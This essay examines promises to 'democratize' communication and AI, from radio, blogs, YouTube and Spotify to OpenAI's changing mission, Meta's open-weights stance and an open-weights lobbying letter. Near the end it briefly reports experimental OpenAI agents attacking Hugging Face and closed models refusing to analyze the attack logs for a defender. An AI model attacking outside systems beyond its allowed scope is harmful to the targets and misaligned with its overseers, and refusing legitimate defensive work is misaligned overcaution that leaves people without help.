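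The German playwright Bertolt Brecht objected that radio listeners could not reply. His *The radio as a communications apparatus* (1932) proposed to "change this apparatus over from distribution to communication", in a translation quoted by the blog post *brecht suggested radio should be peer-to-peer communication*. The Nazis came to power the following year and introduced a cheap radio, the Volksempfänger ("people's receiver"). The number of sets grew every year, according to the Goethe-Institut's *“There was nothing to say” Bertolt Brecht and the radio*, but Brecht had fled the country and the public could no longer hear him or his allies. The number of households with a set was therefore a misleading measure of radio's success.

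Some limit on the number of American stations was probably unavoidable, since two strong signals on one frequency can make both impossible to understand. But the commission did not have to favor networks over colleges, and could have reserved frequencies for nonprofit stations, as many educators asked. The web removed the physical limit, since one person's site does not block another's, so it was a good test of whether a shortage of channels had been the main obstacle to giving everyone a voice.

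### Web publishing

Yochai Benkler, a law professor, made the best-known case that the web had given citizens a stronger voice. In *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), he argued that the web should be compared with the newspapers and television stations that came before it rather than with the utopian hopes of the 1990s. He accepted that a few sites had very large audiences, but he thought that sites on the same subject formed clusters, in which people running moderately popular sites read the obscure ones and passed the best material up to the famous ones. If so, a person could influence public debate without a large audience.

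One of Benkler's examples was a campaign against Sinclair, an American television company that planned to show a film attacking the presidential candidate John Kerry shortly before the 2004 election. Bloggers organized pressure on Sinclair's advertisers, and the company changed its plans.

Matthew Hindman, a political scientist, tested such claims with data on links and visits. He published the results in *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (Hindman, 2008), and the figures here come from a draft, *Voice, Equality, and the Internet* (Hindman, 2007). He first used software to collect web pages on six subjects, including abortion, gun control and the US Congress, starting once from Google's results and once from Yahoo's for each subject. He then counted the links to each site, because people find sites by following links and search engines use links to rank results.

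In 9 of the 12 searches, the ten most popular sites received more than half of all the links. The top 50 received between 70 and 96 percent, even though each search found at least 500 sites and one found more than 3,000. A few leading sites also received most of the links within opposing camps, both among sites that supported abortion rights and among those that opposed them.

Links measure audience only indirectly, so Hindman also obtained visit figures from Hitwise, a company that tracked web traffic. The table compares visits to about 7,000 news and media sites in early 2006 with the circulation of about 1,000 American daily newspapers in December 2003.

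| Outlet's rank | Share of newspaper circulation | Share of visits to news and media sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 19% | 29% |
| 11 to 100 | 42% | 27% |
| 101 to 500 | 30% | 23% |
| Below 500 | 9% | 21% |

The largest and smallest outlets had a bigger share of the audience online than in print, and those in between had a smaller one. Hindman called this the "missing middle". It is a problem for Benkler's account, which depends on moderately popular sites to pass material up to larger ones.

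Newspapers and websites differ in many ways, so Hindman also compared the 200 largest newspapers with their own websites, which mostly carried the same articles. The top ten papers had 30 percent of the group's print circulation but 42 percent of its online visits. The likely reason is that readers no longer had to rely mainly on their local paper. Someone in Provo, Utah, for example, could now read the *New York Times* online for free.

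But national totals leave out part of what readers gained. Few American towns had more than one daily newspaper, so a person with an internet connection had far more choice even if the country's readers concentrated on fewer outlets, as Hindman acknowledged. His figures also can't show how often a story moved from an obscure site to a famous one, which is what Benkler thought mattered.

The evidence on who had a voice is less favorable to Benkler. Hindman cites a 2006 survey that found about 12 million American adults kept a blog, and he estimates from it that about 1.3 million blogs were mainly about politics. Only a few dozen political bloggers had as many readers as a typical college newspaper, and most of them were highly educated professional men. They had found a new way to reach a large audience, and the Sinclair campaign is a reasonable example of what they could do with it. Most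 other bloggers could now publish but had few readers.

### YouTube

YouTube, which opened in 2005 with the slogan "Broadcast Yourself", let far more people publish video, as blogs had done for text. In *TUBE-CENSUS*, Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco (2026) searched nearly two decades of archived web pages and found 106 million YouTube channels by the end of 2023. This is a minimum because the archive did not capture every channel.

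Bärtl (2018), in *YouTube channels, uploads and views*, analyzed a random sample of channels and videos from YouTube's first ten years or so and found that, on average, 3 percent of channels received 85 percent of the views. The top 3 percent's share rose from 64 percent in 2006 to nearly 90 percent in 2016, according to Tubefilter's *Top 3% Of YouTube Creators Received 90% Of Sitewide Views In 2016* (2018). Older channels were much more likely to have a large audience, but a few new ones succeeded quickly, especially in genres where viewers wanted more than existing channels supplied. Bärtl concluded that the "broadcast yourself" promise was not a complete fiction.

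A percentage can make the group at the top sound smaller than it is. Three percent of 106 million channels is more than 3 million, far more than the number of people who ever ran a television station. If YouTube had kept only its best 1,000 channels, the top 3 percent would have been 30 channels and might well have had a smaller share of views. The share of views held by a fixed percentage of channels can therefore rise even as more channels gain a real audience. A better indicator would be the number of channels each year with an audience above a given size, such as 10,000 regular viewers.

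Low view counts do not always mean failure. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to draw random samples of YouTube videos, most of which an ordinary search would never bring up. In its example sample, a video with 150 views had more views than about two-thirds of the videos. Many of the people who upload these videos do not seem to want a broad audience. A parent who posts a school concert for the grandparents has succeeded with four views. An assessment of whether YouTube kept its promise should ideally count only people who were trying to reach strangers, but view counts alone do not identify them.

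### How open entry can concentrate attention

Attention can become more concentrated when anyone can publish, partly because people faced with millions of options need shortcuts. Search results, rankings and recommendations from friends tend to lead many people to the same places.

The web made distribution cheap, but reporting a war or filming a drama remained expensive. Hindman calculated that printing and distribution made up only about a third of 2005 operating costs at Knight Ridder, then the second-largest American newspaper company. A small publisher that saves on paper still can't afford the reporters, and publishers that can afford good reporting can now sell it everywhere at little extra cost.

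Popularity can also lead to more popularity, which sociologists call cumulative advantage. Suppose that two equally good songs have one download each, and that every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener is equally likely to pick either. If she picks song A, it has two of the three downloads, so the second listener picks it with a probability of two-thirds. If he does, the probability rises to three-quarters for the third listener.

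When the two songs have 100 downloads between them, every split from 99–1 to 1–99 is equally likely, so the chance that one song has at least 75 is about half. If listeners had ignored the counts and chosen by coin toss, the chance would have been less than one in a million. One song can become a hit and the other a flop even though they are equally good and nobody has cheated.

Songs differ in quality, so finding out how much popularity matters takes an experiment. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran one, usually called Music Lab, and reported it in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked.

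The researchers randomly assigned visitors to different versions of the site. In one version, people saw only the names of the songs and bands. In eight others, called worlds, they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so a song's quality could not explain why it did much better in one world than in another.

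Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same number of downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. The coefficient was roughly 0.25 among people who could not see what others had chosen. It rose to about 0.35 when people could see the download counts but the songs appeared in random order, and to about 0.5 in a second round, when the site listed the most downloaded songs first.

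Success also became harder to predict. The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among listeners who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. But songs between those extremes could finish almost anywhere.

The participants were mostly young, the songs were free, and no record company was spending money on promotion, so the exact figures may not apply to real music sales. The experiment is still the strongest evidence in this area, because random assignment rules out explanations that the data on links and views leave open. It also suggests that whoever designs the list has considerable influence over who gets an audience. Bärtl points out that YouTube controls its search and recommendation systems and could adjust them to give newcomers a better chance.

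### What listeners gained from new music

When success is hard to predict, releasing more albums can also uncover hits that would otherwise have been missed. When recording and distributing an album was expensive, record companies could release only the artists they thought most promising. Suppose a company can afford to release 10 of 30 albums, and 3 of the 30 would become hits. If it can spot the hits, releasing the other 20 adds little, but if it is guessing, it will on average release one hit and leave two unreleased.

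Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel applied this reasoning to recorded music in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018). Digital technology made recording and distribution much cheaper, and the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. Some of the additional releases became popular even though nobody would have predicted it. In a 2016 working-paper version, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that the additional releases benefited consumers nearly 20 times as much as if they had all been the least popular music in the catalog.

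That estimate depends on a statistical model of what people buy and on assumptions about how well record companies can predict success. If the companies were better at predicting it than Aguiar and Waldfogel assumed, the gain is smaller. Still, open entry can be worthwhile even if most newcomers fail, because listeners can benefit greatly from the few who succeed, including artists whom record companies would once have turned away. Open entry does much less for the typical musician, who can now release an album but still has very few listeners.

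### Facebook's Free Basics

In 2013 Facebook, now called Meta, announced a plan to help bring the internet to the billions of people without it. The main product was an app, later named Free Basics, that let people open a limited set of websites, including Facebook, on their phones without paying for data. Facebook signed up phone companies to carry the app, and it set technical rules for the sites.

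Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, defended the app in the *Times of India* in December 2015. He compared it to a public library, which does not hold every book but is still useful to people who can't afford to buy any. Indian campaigners replied that a library does not belong to one of the authors whose books it holds. They feared that Facebook would decide which parts of the internet poor people could use, and that Indian start-ups outside the app would struggle to compete with sites that cost nothing to visit.

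India's telecommunications regulator sided with the campaigners in February 2016. It barred phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on the site. This made Free Basics illegal. The regulator reasoned that most Indians were not yet online, so a phone company that offered only some sites for free could shape their whole experience of the internet. Facebook withdrew the app from India within days.

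The two sides disagreed about whether a limited service would lead people to the full internet or keep them from it. Facebook said that half of the people who first went online through Free Basics were paying for full access within 30 days, but outsiders could not check this. The Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that campaigns for cheaper access, surveyed phone users in eight developing countries in 2016 and found that 88 percent of those who used free-data offers of this general kind had been online before. The offers may have saved these people money, but their main promise was to bring new people online, and they brought relatively few.

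Data became cheap in India without Free Basics. Reliance Jio, a new phone company, entered the market in September 2016 with several months of free data, and its rivals cut their prices. Internet use then grew very quickly. This suggests that price was a major obstacle, and that competition could lower it without one company selecting the websites. It doesn't prove that the regulator was right, since Free Basics might have helped some people sooner.

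### Spotify's million artists

The music-streaming company Spotify describes its mission partly as "giving a million creative artists the opportunity to live off their art". The number makes this more specific than most democratization claims, but Spotify sets no deadline and does not say how much income counts as a living.

According to *Loud & Clear*, Spotify's annual report on its payments, the company paid out about $10 billion in 2024, and nearly 1,500 artists each generated more than $1 million. The artist ranked 100,000th generated almost $6,000, compared with less than $600 ten years earlier. These are Spotify's own figures, but the company has little reason to understate its payments.

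Spotify estimates that an artist's recordings earn about four times as much from all sources as from Spotify alone. On that basis, the recordings of the 100,000th highest-earning artist generated about $24,000. Record companies and others take their share before the artist is paid, and an "artist" may be a band of four. Even if $24,000 counts as a living and the artist keeps all of it, only about 100,000 artists reached that level, which is at most a tenth of Spotify's target of one million.

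Spotify could reply that many musicians also earn money from concerts, and that it promised an opportunity rather than an income. The first reply is fair, although concerts would have to make up most of the difference. The second reply makes the promise almost impossible to test, because every musician who can upload a song has an opportunity of some kind.

The tenfold rise at rank 100,000 is better evidence for Spotify's claim, since it shows that payments have grown well beyond the most popular artists. But Spotify became much larger over those ten years, and streaming replaced much of the income musicians had earned from CDs and downloads. To show that more artists can make a living, Spotify would need to compare their total income before and after that shift. The company also sets the terms of payment, and since 2024 a track has had to reach 1,000 streams in a year before it earns any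 recording royalties.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Promise | Did entry widen? | Did audience or income widen? | Who came to control distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American radio | Many voices and two-way communication | Yes in the early 1920s, but it narrowed after 1927 | Far more people listened, mostly to network programs | Federal regulators, NBC and CBS |
| Web publishing | Every citizen a publisher | Yes, enormously | The largest and smallest outlets gained share and the middle lost it | Search engines and large news sites |
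| YouTube | "Broadcast Yourself" | Yes, to at least 106 million channels | Views became more concentrated, but some newcomers succeeded | YouTube |
| Free Basics | Internet access for people without it | For users, a little; websites had to meet Facebook's rules | Unclear | Facebook and phone companies, until India's regulator stopped it there |
| Spotify | A million artists able to live off their art | Yes | More artists earn something, but far fewer than a million earn a living | Spotify and the record companies |

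The cases in this table are well known partly because grand promises with disappointing results attract historians and critics. Technologies that, with little fanfare, let more people communicate, such as the telephone and the photocopier, get less attention. The number of disappointments in the table is therefore poor evidence that such promises usually fail.

Enthusiasts also choose their examples selectively, and those who compare the internet with the printing press seldom mention radio. Hindman records that Joe Trippi, who managed Howard Dean's campaign for the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination, called the internet the most democratizing innovation ever, ahead of the printing press.

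To estimate more fairly how often these promises come true, a researcher would need to set a rule for choosing cases before looking at the results. For example, they could list every communication technology that a particular magazine described as democratizing between 1900 and 2000, then check what happened to each one. Until someone does this, anyone who compares a new technology to radio should at least be able to name the scarce resource that corresponds to radio frequencies and say who will allocate it.

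## What does the promise do for an AI company?

Many of the promises about radio and the web came from enthusiasts with nothing to sell, but AI companies make promises about their own products. These promises can help a company hire, raise money and answer critics whether or not they come true. That is a reason to look closely at the wording, and especially at what a company removes when a commitment becomes expensive. It doesn't make the promises false, since a company can also profit by keeping its word.

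### OpenAI's mission, 2015 to 2024

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In its founding announcement, it said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase. The copy of the announcement now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) still has its original date, but the sentence ends at "as possible", without "safely". The lab also aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders", and promised to share any patents with the world and encourage its researchers to publish.

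The announcement did not offer the public a say in decisions. In June 2015 Sam Altman had suggested to Elon Musk, his co-founder, that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. A board of five, including the two of them, would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Ten years later, in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman recalled that many people around the lab in its early days thought only "a few trusted people" should control AI.

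Within a month of the launch, the founders had also agreed in private that their openness would be temporary. Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival lab DeepMind, had emailed Musk to argue against publishing everything, according to a copy at Internal Tech Emails. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

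OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange in reply to a lawsuit by Musk accusing the company of abandoning its mission. In the main text of the reply, the quotation stops just before a parenthetical remark in which Sutskever said that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". He also had a safety reason for his view, since a careless group with enough hardware might use published research to build something dangerous. Both reasons were probably sincere, but people who read the 2015 announcement did not know about either.

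OpenAI made part of the change public in its 2018 Charter, where it wrote that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It promised to use any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", but did not explain how much concentration would be undue. It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty" (a duty to act in someone else's interest) was to humanity. OpenAI said that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

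OpenAI's tax filings are a more regular record of its stated mission. American nonprofits describe their mission to the tax authority every year, and the authority can use the description to judge whether an organization should keep its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings for 2016 to 2024.

| Filing for | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants the benefits of AI to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", is "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and will "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
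| 2018 | Drops the sharing of plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaces helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it |
| 2022 | Adds that AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | Keeps only the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI's 2024 mission statement dropped the phrase "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", which had been in every earlier filing. For a democratization claim, this matters more than the loss of "safely", which has received most of the attention, including in the headline of Gioino (2026), *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Suppose AI added $1 trillion to the world's income in a year, and each of 8 billion people received one dollar while a company's shareholders received the other $992 billion. This would benefit all of humanity,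 as the 2024 wording requires, but the gains would not be evenly distributed.

Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that it changed the wording to serve the same goal. The tax form asks for a brief description, so the shorter text is weak evidence that the company's goal changed. But OpenAI chose which words to keep, and it kept the ones that are easiest to satisfy.

### The principles of April 2026

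*Our principles* (Altman, April 26, 2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under the first, the company says it will resist AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few". According to Altman, this requires that everyone have access to AI and that key decisions about it be made through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs".

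Altman promises what Seger and colleagues call the democratization of use and of governance. His promise on governance goes further than anything OpenAI announced in 2015. He is vaguer about profits and leaves that problem mostly to governments, which he suggests may need to consider "new economic models" so that everyone can take part in creating value.

Altman does not say when people will get access, how many will get it or at what price. He does not identify the key decisions or describe a process that would count as democratic, so OpenAI could survey its users, ignore the results and still claim to have consulted the public. He comes closest to a testable statement about capability under empowerment, where he wants users to "reliably be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks". An experiment could measure that, but he does not specify which users he means or compare them with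 anyone.

Statements of principle, like national constitutions, are usually general, so it may be unfair to expect targets in one. But courts interpret a constitution, whereas OpenAI interprets its own principles and can revise them. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why they change, a promise outsiders can check. He also warns that the company may at times have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience", so access depends on OpenAI's judgment of when that trade is necessary.

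Altman attributes OpenAI's spending to a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". He writes that the company does things that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small and pushing to build data centers around the world. The argument is that prosperity for everyone requires AI for everyone, which in turn requires abundant, cheap computing power that someone has to pay for.

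More data centers could mean more access, since Altman wrote in his 2025 letter that OpenAI could not meet demand and had to limit use of its systems. But a company that cared only about outgrowing its rivals would buy the same chips. The purchases were also enormous before Altman published the principles. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft as part of its restructuring in October 2025. Better evidence of the motive would be how OpenAI divides its compute among free users, paying customers and the training of new models, and whether the share for free users grows as capacity does.

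Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noticed that the new principles omit OpenAI's earlier pledge to stop competing with a careful rival, and concluded that the company would no longer step aside. That conclusion may be premature, because Altman did not withdraw the 2018 Charter, and an agreement with California requires OpenAI to publish it. OpenAI now has two sets of principles, and only the Charter contains the pledge.

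### Meta's changing position

Meta's promise was more specific than OpenAI's because it named a method, open source. In a 2024 post, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source would give more people access to AI and ensure that power "isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He left room to withhold future models, saying on a podcast that year that a significant change in model capability might make release unsafe. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

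Meta's releases fit the term "open source" only loosely, because in software it normally means that anyone may use, change and share the code for any purpose. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the license for Meta's Llama 2 model required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which it could refuse. Stefano Maffulli, who ran the organization that maintains the definition of open source, objected that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Almost everyone except very large companies could still download the model, but the restriction protected Meta from the rivals best placed to compete with it.

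On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg returned to the subject in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". With "resume" and "some", he acknowledged that Meta had paused its releases and was not promising to open everything. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), the company said it was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would open those of "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2, its foundational model, in the coming weeks. So when Zuckerberg published the essay, people could not yet download any version of Muse Spark 1.2, the more important of the two models.

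Zuckerberg now proposes to spread power mainly through a personal agent, an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, which Meta will offer to billions of people. This shifts the emphasis from model weights that users control to a service that Meta runs, although he promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a person's information.

Zuckerberg supports the plan with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when the two sides often differ in skill and resources.

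The conclusion follows only if the lawyers are about equally good, and Meta's plan makes that doubtful. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more compute. He expects the auction to direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". But people's bids depend on how much money they have as well as how much they need the result. A landlord with 500 apartments could outbid a tenant who needs one repair, even if the repair matters far more to the tenant. Both would have a superintelligent lawyer, but the landlord's could spend longer on the case. Whether this would matter depends on how much the extra compute improves the result, which Zuckerberg does not discuss.

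404 Media described the essay as a defense against the backlash to AI and to Meta's own practices. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI-risk campaign group Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was ultimately one of "human replacement and disempowerment". He would prefer a government-led pause on advanced AI and a focus on controllable tools. Zuckerberg thinks the greater danger is that a few institutions keep the most capable systems to themselves. Both men fear that ordinary people will lose power, so a company's concern about concentrated power does not by itself settle whether it should release more or less.

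### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind make more modest promises about who will have AI. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic's founding documents commit it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Neither text includes a promise that everyone will have access or that power will be dispersed, so either company could restrict a model to a few laboratories and still fulfil its mission if their discoveries reached everyone. That restriction would conflict with OpenAI's first principle and Meta's 2024 argument for open source. A mission to benefit humanity is even harder to test than a promise of access.

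Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must also pursue a stated public purpose, and each has a further body meant to protect that purpose. Lévesque argues that all of them still follow the market and resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". If she is right, the differences in wording matter less than the companies' shared need for capital. But "any" is too strong, because the chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified that the committee formally asked to delay two models and met no resistance.

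### Recruits, investors and developers

In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente argued that expectations about a technology attract money and talent, persuade different groups to work toward the same future and make a project seem legitimate. A promise can have these effects before anyone can check it, and they can help it come true. But a promise can also bring in resources and then fail.

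Before OpenAI launched, for example, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. They announced $1 billion in commitments. OpenAI later said that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

The founders also used the mission to hire. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote to Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. In his draft, he admitted that the pay was low compared with other offers but hoped that the goal and structure would matter most to "the best in the field". The published version included the same hope but mentioned difficult work instead of low pay.

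OpenAI needed money as well as idealism to attract researchers. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers, he proposed raising everyone's pay, and OpenAI soon raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. The mission still gave the small lab something else to offer, and researchers who accepted less than they could have earned elsewhere presumably took that mission seriously.

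To investors, a promise to reach everyone means a very large market. In his 2025 letter, Altman argued that making OpenAI's services available to all of humanity required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. He gave this as a reason to replace the company's cap on investors' profits with ordinary shares. He therefore used a promise of wider use to justify giving investors a claim on more of the profits. Wider use may have depended on removing the cap, if investors would not have paid for the data centers under it. In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for selling shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

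Openness can also bring in free labor and customers. Osborne examined why companies donated 43 AI software projects to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software. He analyzed the companies' pitches and blog posts, sent a questionnaire and interviewed people involved. The motives included attracting outside contributors, cutting development costs and influencing industry standards. Giving up sole control of a project often made these gains possible. Individual developers inside the companies frequently championed the donations, so it would be wrong to assume executives planned every one.

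Meta's leaders have acknowledged that releasing models openly serves the company's interests. When Meta released Llama 2, its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that "openness isn't altruism". Zuckerberg later said of Llama 3 that the more people used the model, the better Meta could make it. Openness does not always bring such benefits. Osborne cites a study of PyTorch, a set of programming tools for building AI. After Meta handed PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, chip makers contributed more and Meta contributed less, with no net increase in activity.

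These motives help readers decide which parts of a democratization claim to believe. A company that gains when outsiders adopt its software has a strong reason to make adoption easy, so its promise of wider use is fairly credible. The same motive gives it no reason to share profits, and it gives up control only where doing so brings in more contributors.

A company can use one word to appeal to several audiences because each interprets it differently. Tarleton Gillespie's *The Politics of 'Platforms'* (2010) describes how YouTube did this by calling itself a platform. It could present itself to users as a place to speak, to advertisers as a base for reaching customers, and to lawmakers as a neutral host that should not be held responsible for what people posted. "Democratize" works in a similar way. A recruit can take it as a cause to work for, a customer as a promise of low prices, and a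 regulator as a check on power, without the company ever having to say which it meant.

The last of these meanings is especially useful to a large AI company. Altman and Zuckerberg both raise the fear that a few companies will control superintelligence, and propose that their own companies build more of it and distribute it widely. Zuckerberg argues that the balance of power will favor institutions if labs focused on serving them lead, and individuals if Meta's principles lead. This turns a criticism of large AI companies into a reason for one of them to grow, though they may be right that several strong competitors are safer than one. A reader can test this argument by asking whether it would sound as convincing from a competitor.

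### Can a promise bind the company?

People who have relied on a promise can also use it against the company. In April 2025, for example, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit arguing that removing the nonprofit from control would violate the company's mission. Van Lente had earlier described how a promise about technology can become a requirement once others accept it.

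The lawsuit did not settle whether the mission binds OpenAI. After a three-week trial, jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

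State officials had more success. OpenAI at first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice notes in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), so even this broad phrase gave the attorney general authority to intervene. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), but by then it had already dropped the original plan after discussions with both states.

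Under the final terms, the nonprofit kept control and a stake of about 26 percent. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and the nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires OpenAI to publish its Charter, report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

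These constraints are real but mostly concern safety. None obliges OpenAI to keep a free version, charge an affordable price or distribute benefits evenly. When the directors set prices, they may weigh shareholders' interests against the mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability whom Gioino quotes, worried that boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety because the mission no longer mentions it. The agreements partly address that worry, but his reasoning applies better to the promise of wide and even distribution, because OpenAI dropped it from the mission statement and no specific condition replaces it. The Charter's pledge not to "unduly concentrate power" remains, but to enforce it an attorney general would first have to persuade a court of what "unduly" means.

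Critics disagree about how much the nonprofit's control is worth. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, thought the result still contradicted OpenAI's charitable mission but was a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

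The record since then is mixed. The safety committee's two requests for delays are some evidence against Weissman, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which models they concerned or why the committee made them. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. On September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director without a seat on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, reports that the other nine directors sit on both boards. The first public report on the mission was due later that month. The agreement does not specify what such a report must measure, so OpenAI could comply by reporting only user figures.

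California has since used OpenAI's public statements against it in court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public with assurances that it tested its models securely. The suit followed a July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations, which concern safety rather than access. The state can check a statement that OpenAI monitored its tests against the company's records of them. It would have much more trouble proving that OpenAI had failed to "resist" the concentration of power, because Altman never specified what resisting would involve.

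## How is the promise used in lobbying?

Companies also use the promise of wide access when they lobby governments. A lobbying argument is easier to test than a mission statement because it supports a particular policy, so a reader can ask who would gain access to what if the government adopted that policy.

### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered responses including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026). It reportedly also considered a ban on Chinese open models. On July 24, a group of 25 companies and organizations published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026).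 The letter doesn't mention China and defends open-weight models in general, on four grounds.

The signatories first argue that open weights widen access. Few organizations can train an advanced model from scratch, and using frontier models for every task is expensive. With open weights, a start-up or university can build on an existing model and save frontier models for the problems that need them. This is the easiest part of the argument to check, since anyone can see whether a model is available to download. However, open-weight models lag some months behind the best closed ones. Those who benefit directly are mostly organizations with the staff and hardware to run a model. Other people benefit if those organizations offer them something better or cheaper.

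The signatories next argue that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". If many companies can adapt and sell the same model, none of them can charge much more than the others. This is a good reason to expect lower prices but a weaker reason to expect profits to spread, because competition among model sellers can leave the profits with their chip suppliers.

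The third ground is customer control. A business that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data private, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier. But this control doesn't extend to other people the model affects. For example, a property company that runs its own model to screen tenants gains control without giving its tenants any more.

Security is the most disputed issue. The signatories concede that developers cannot take back released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. They also argue that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can examine, and that relying on a few closed models leaves everyone exposed if one of them fails. Their main comparison is with open-source software, which can be more secure because many people inspect it.

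The comparison with open-source software holds only in part. A programmer can read open-source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can find a fault by reading a model's parameters that way. Researchers can, however, test a downloaded model more freely than one on a company's servers. Most users of faulty software want it fixed, but someone who downloaded a model to write malicious code has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

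An incident that same month supports the point about defenders. After OpenAI's experimental agents attacked it, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial closed models, which refused for security reasons. It used open models on its own hardware instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. This is one case, and closed developers could avoid such refusals by giving trusted defenders fuller access.

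### The requests and the passage on distillation

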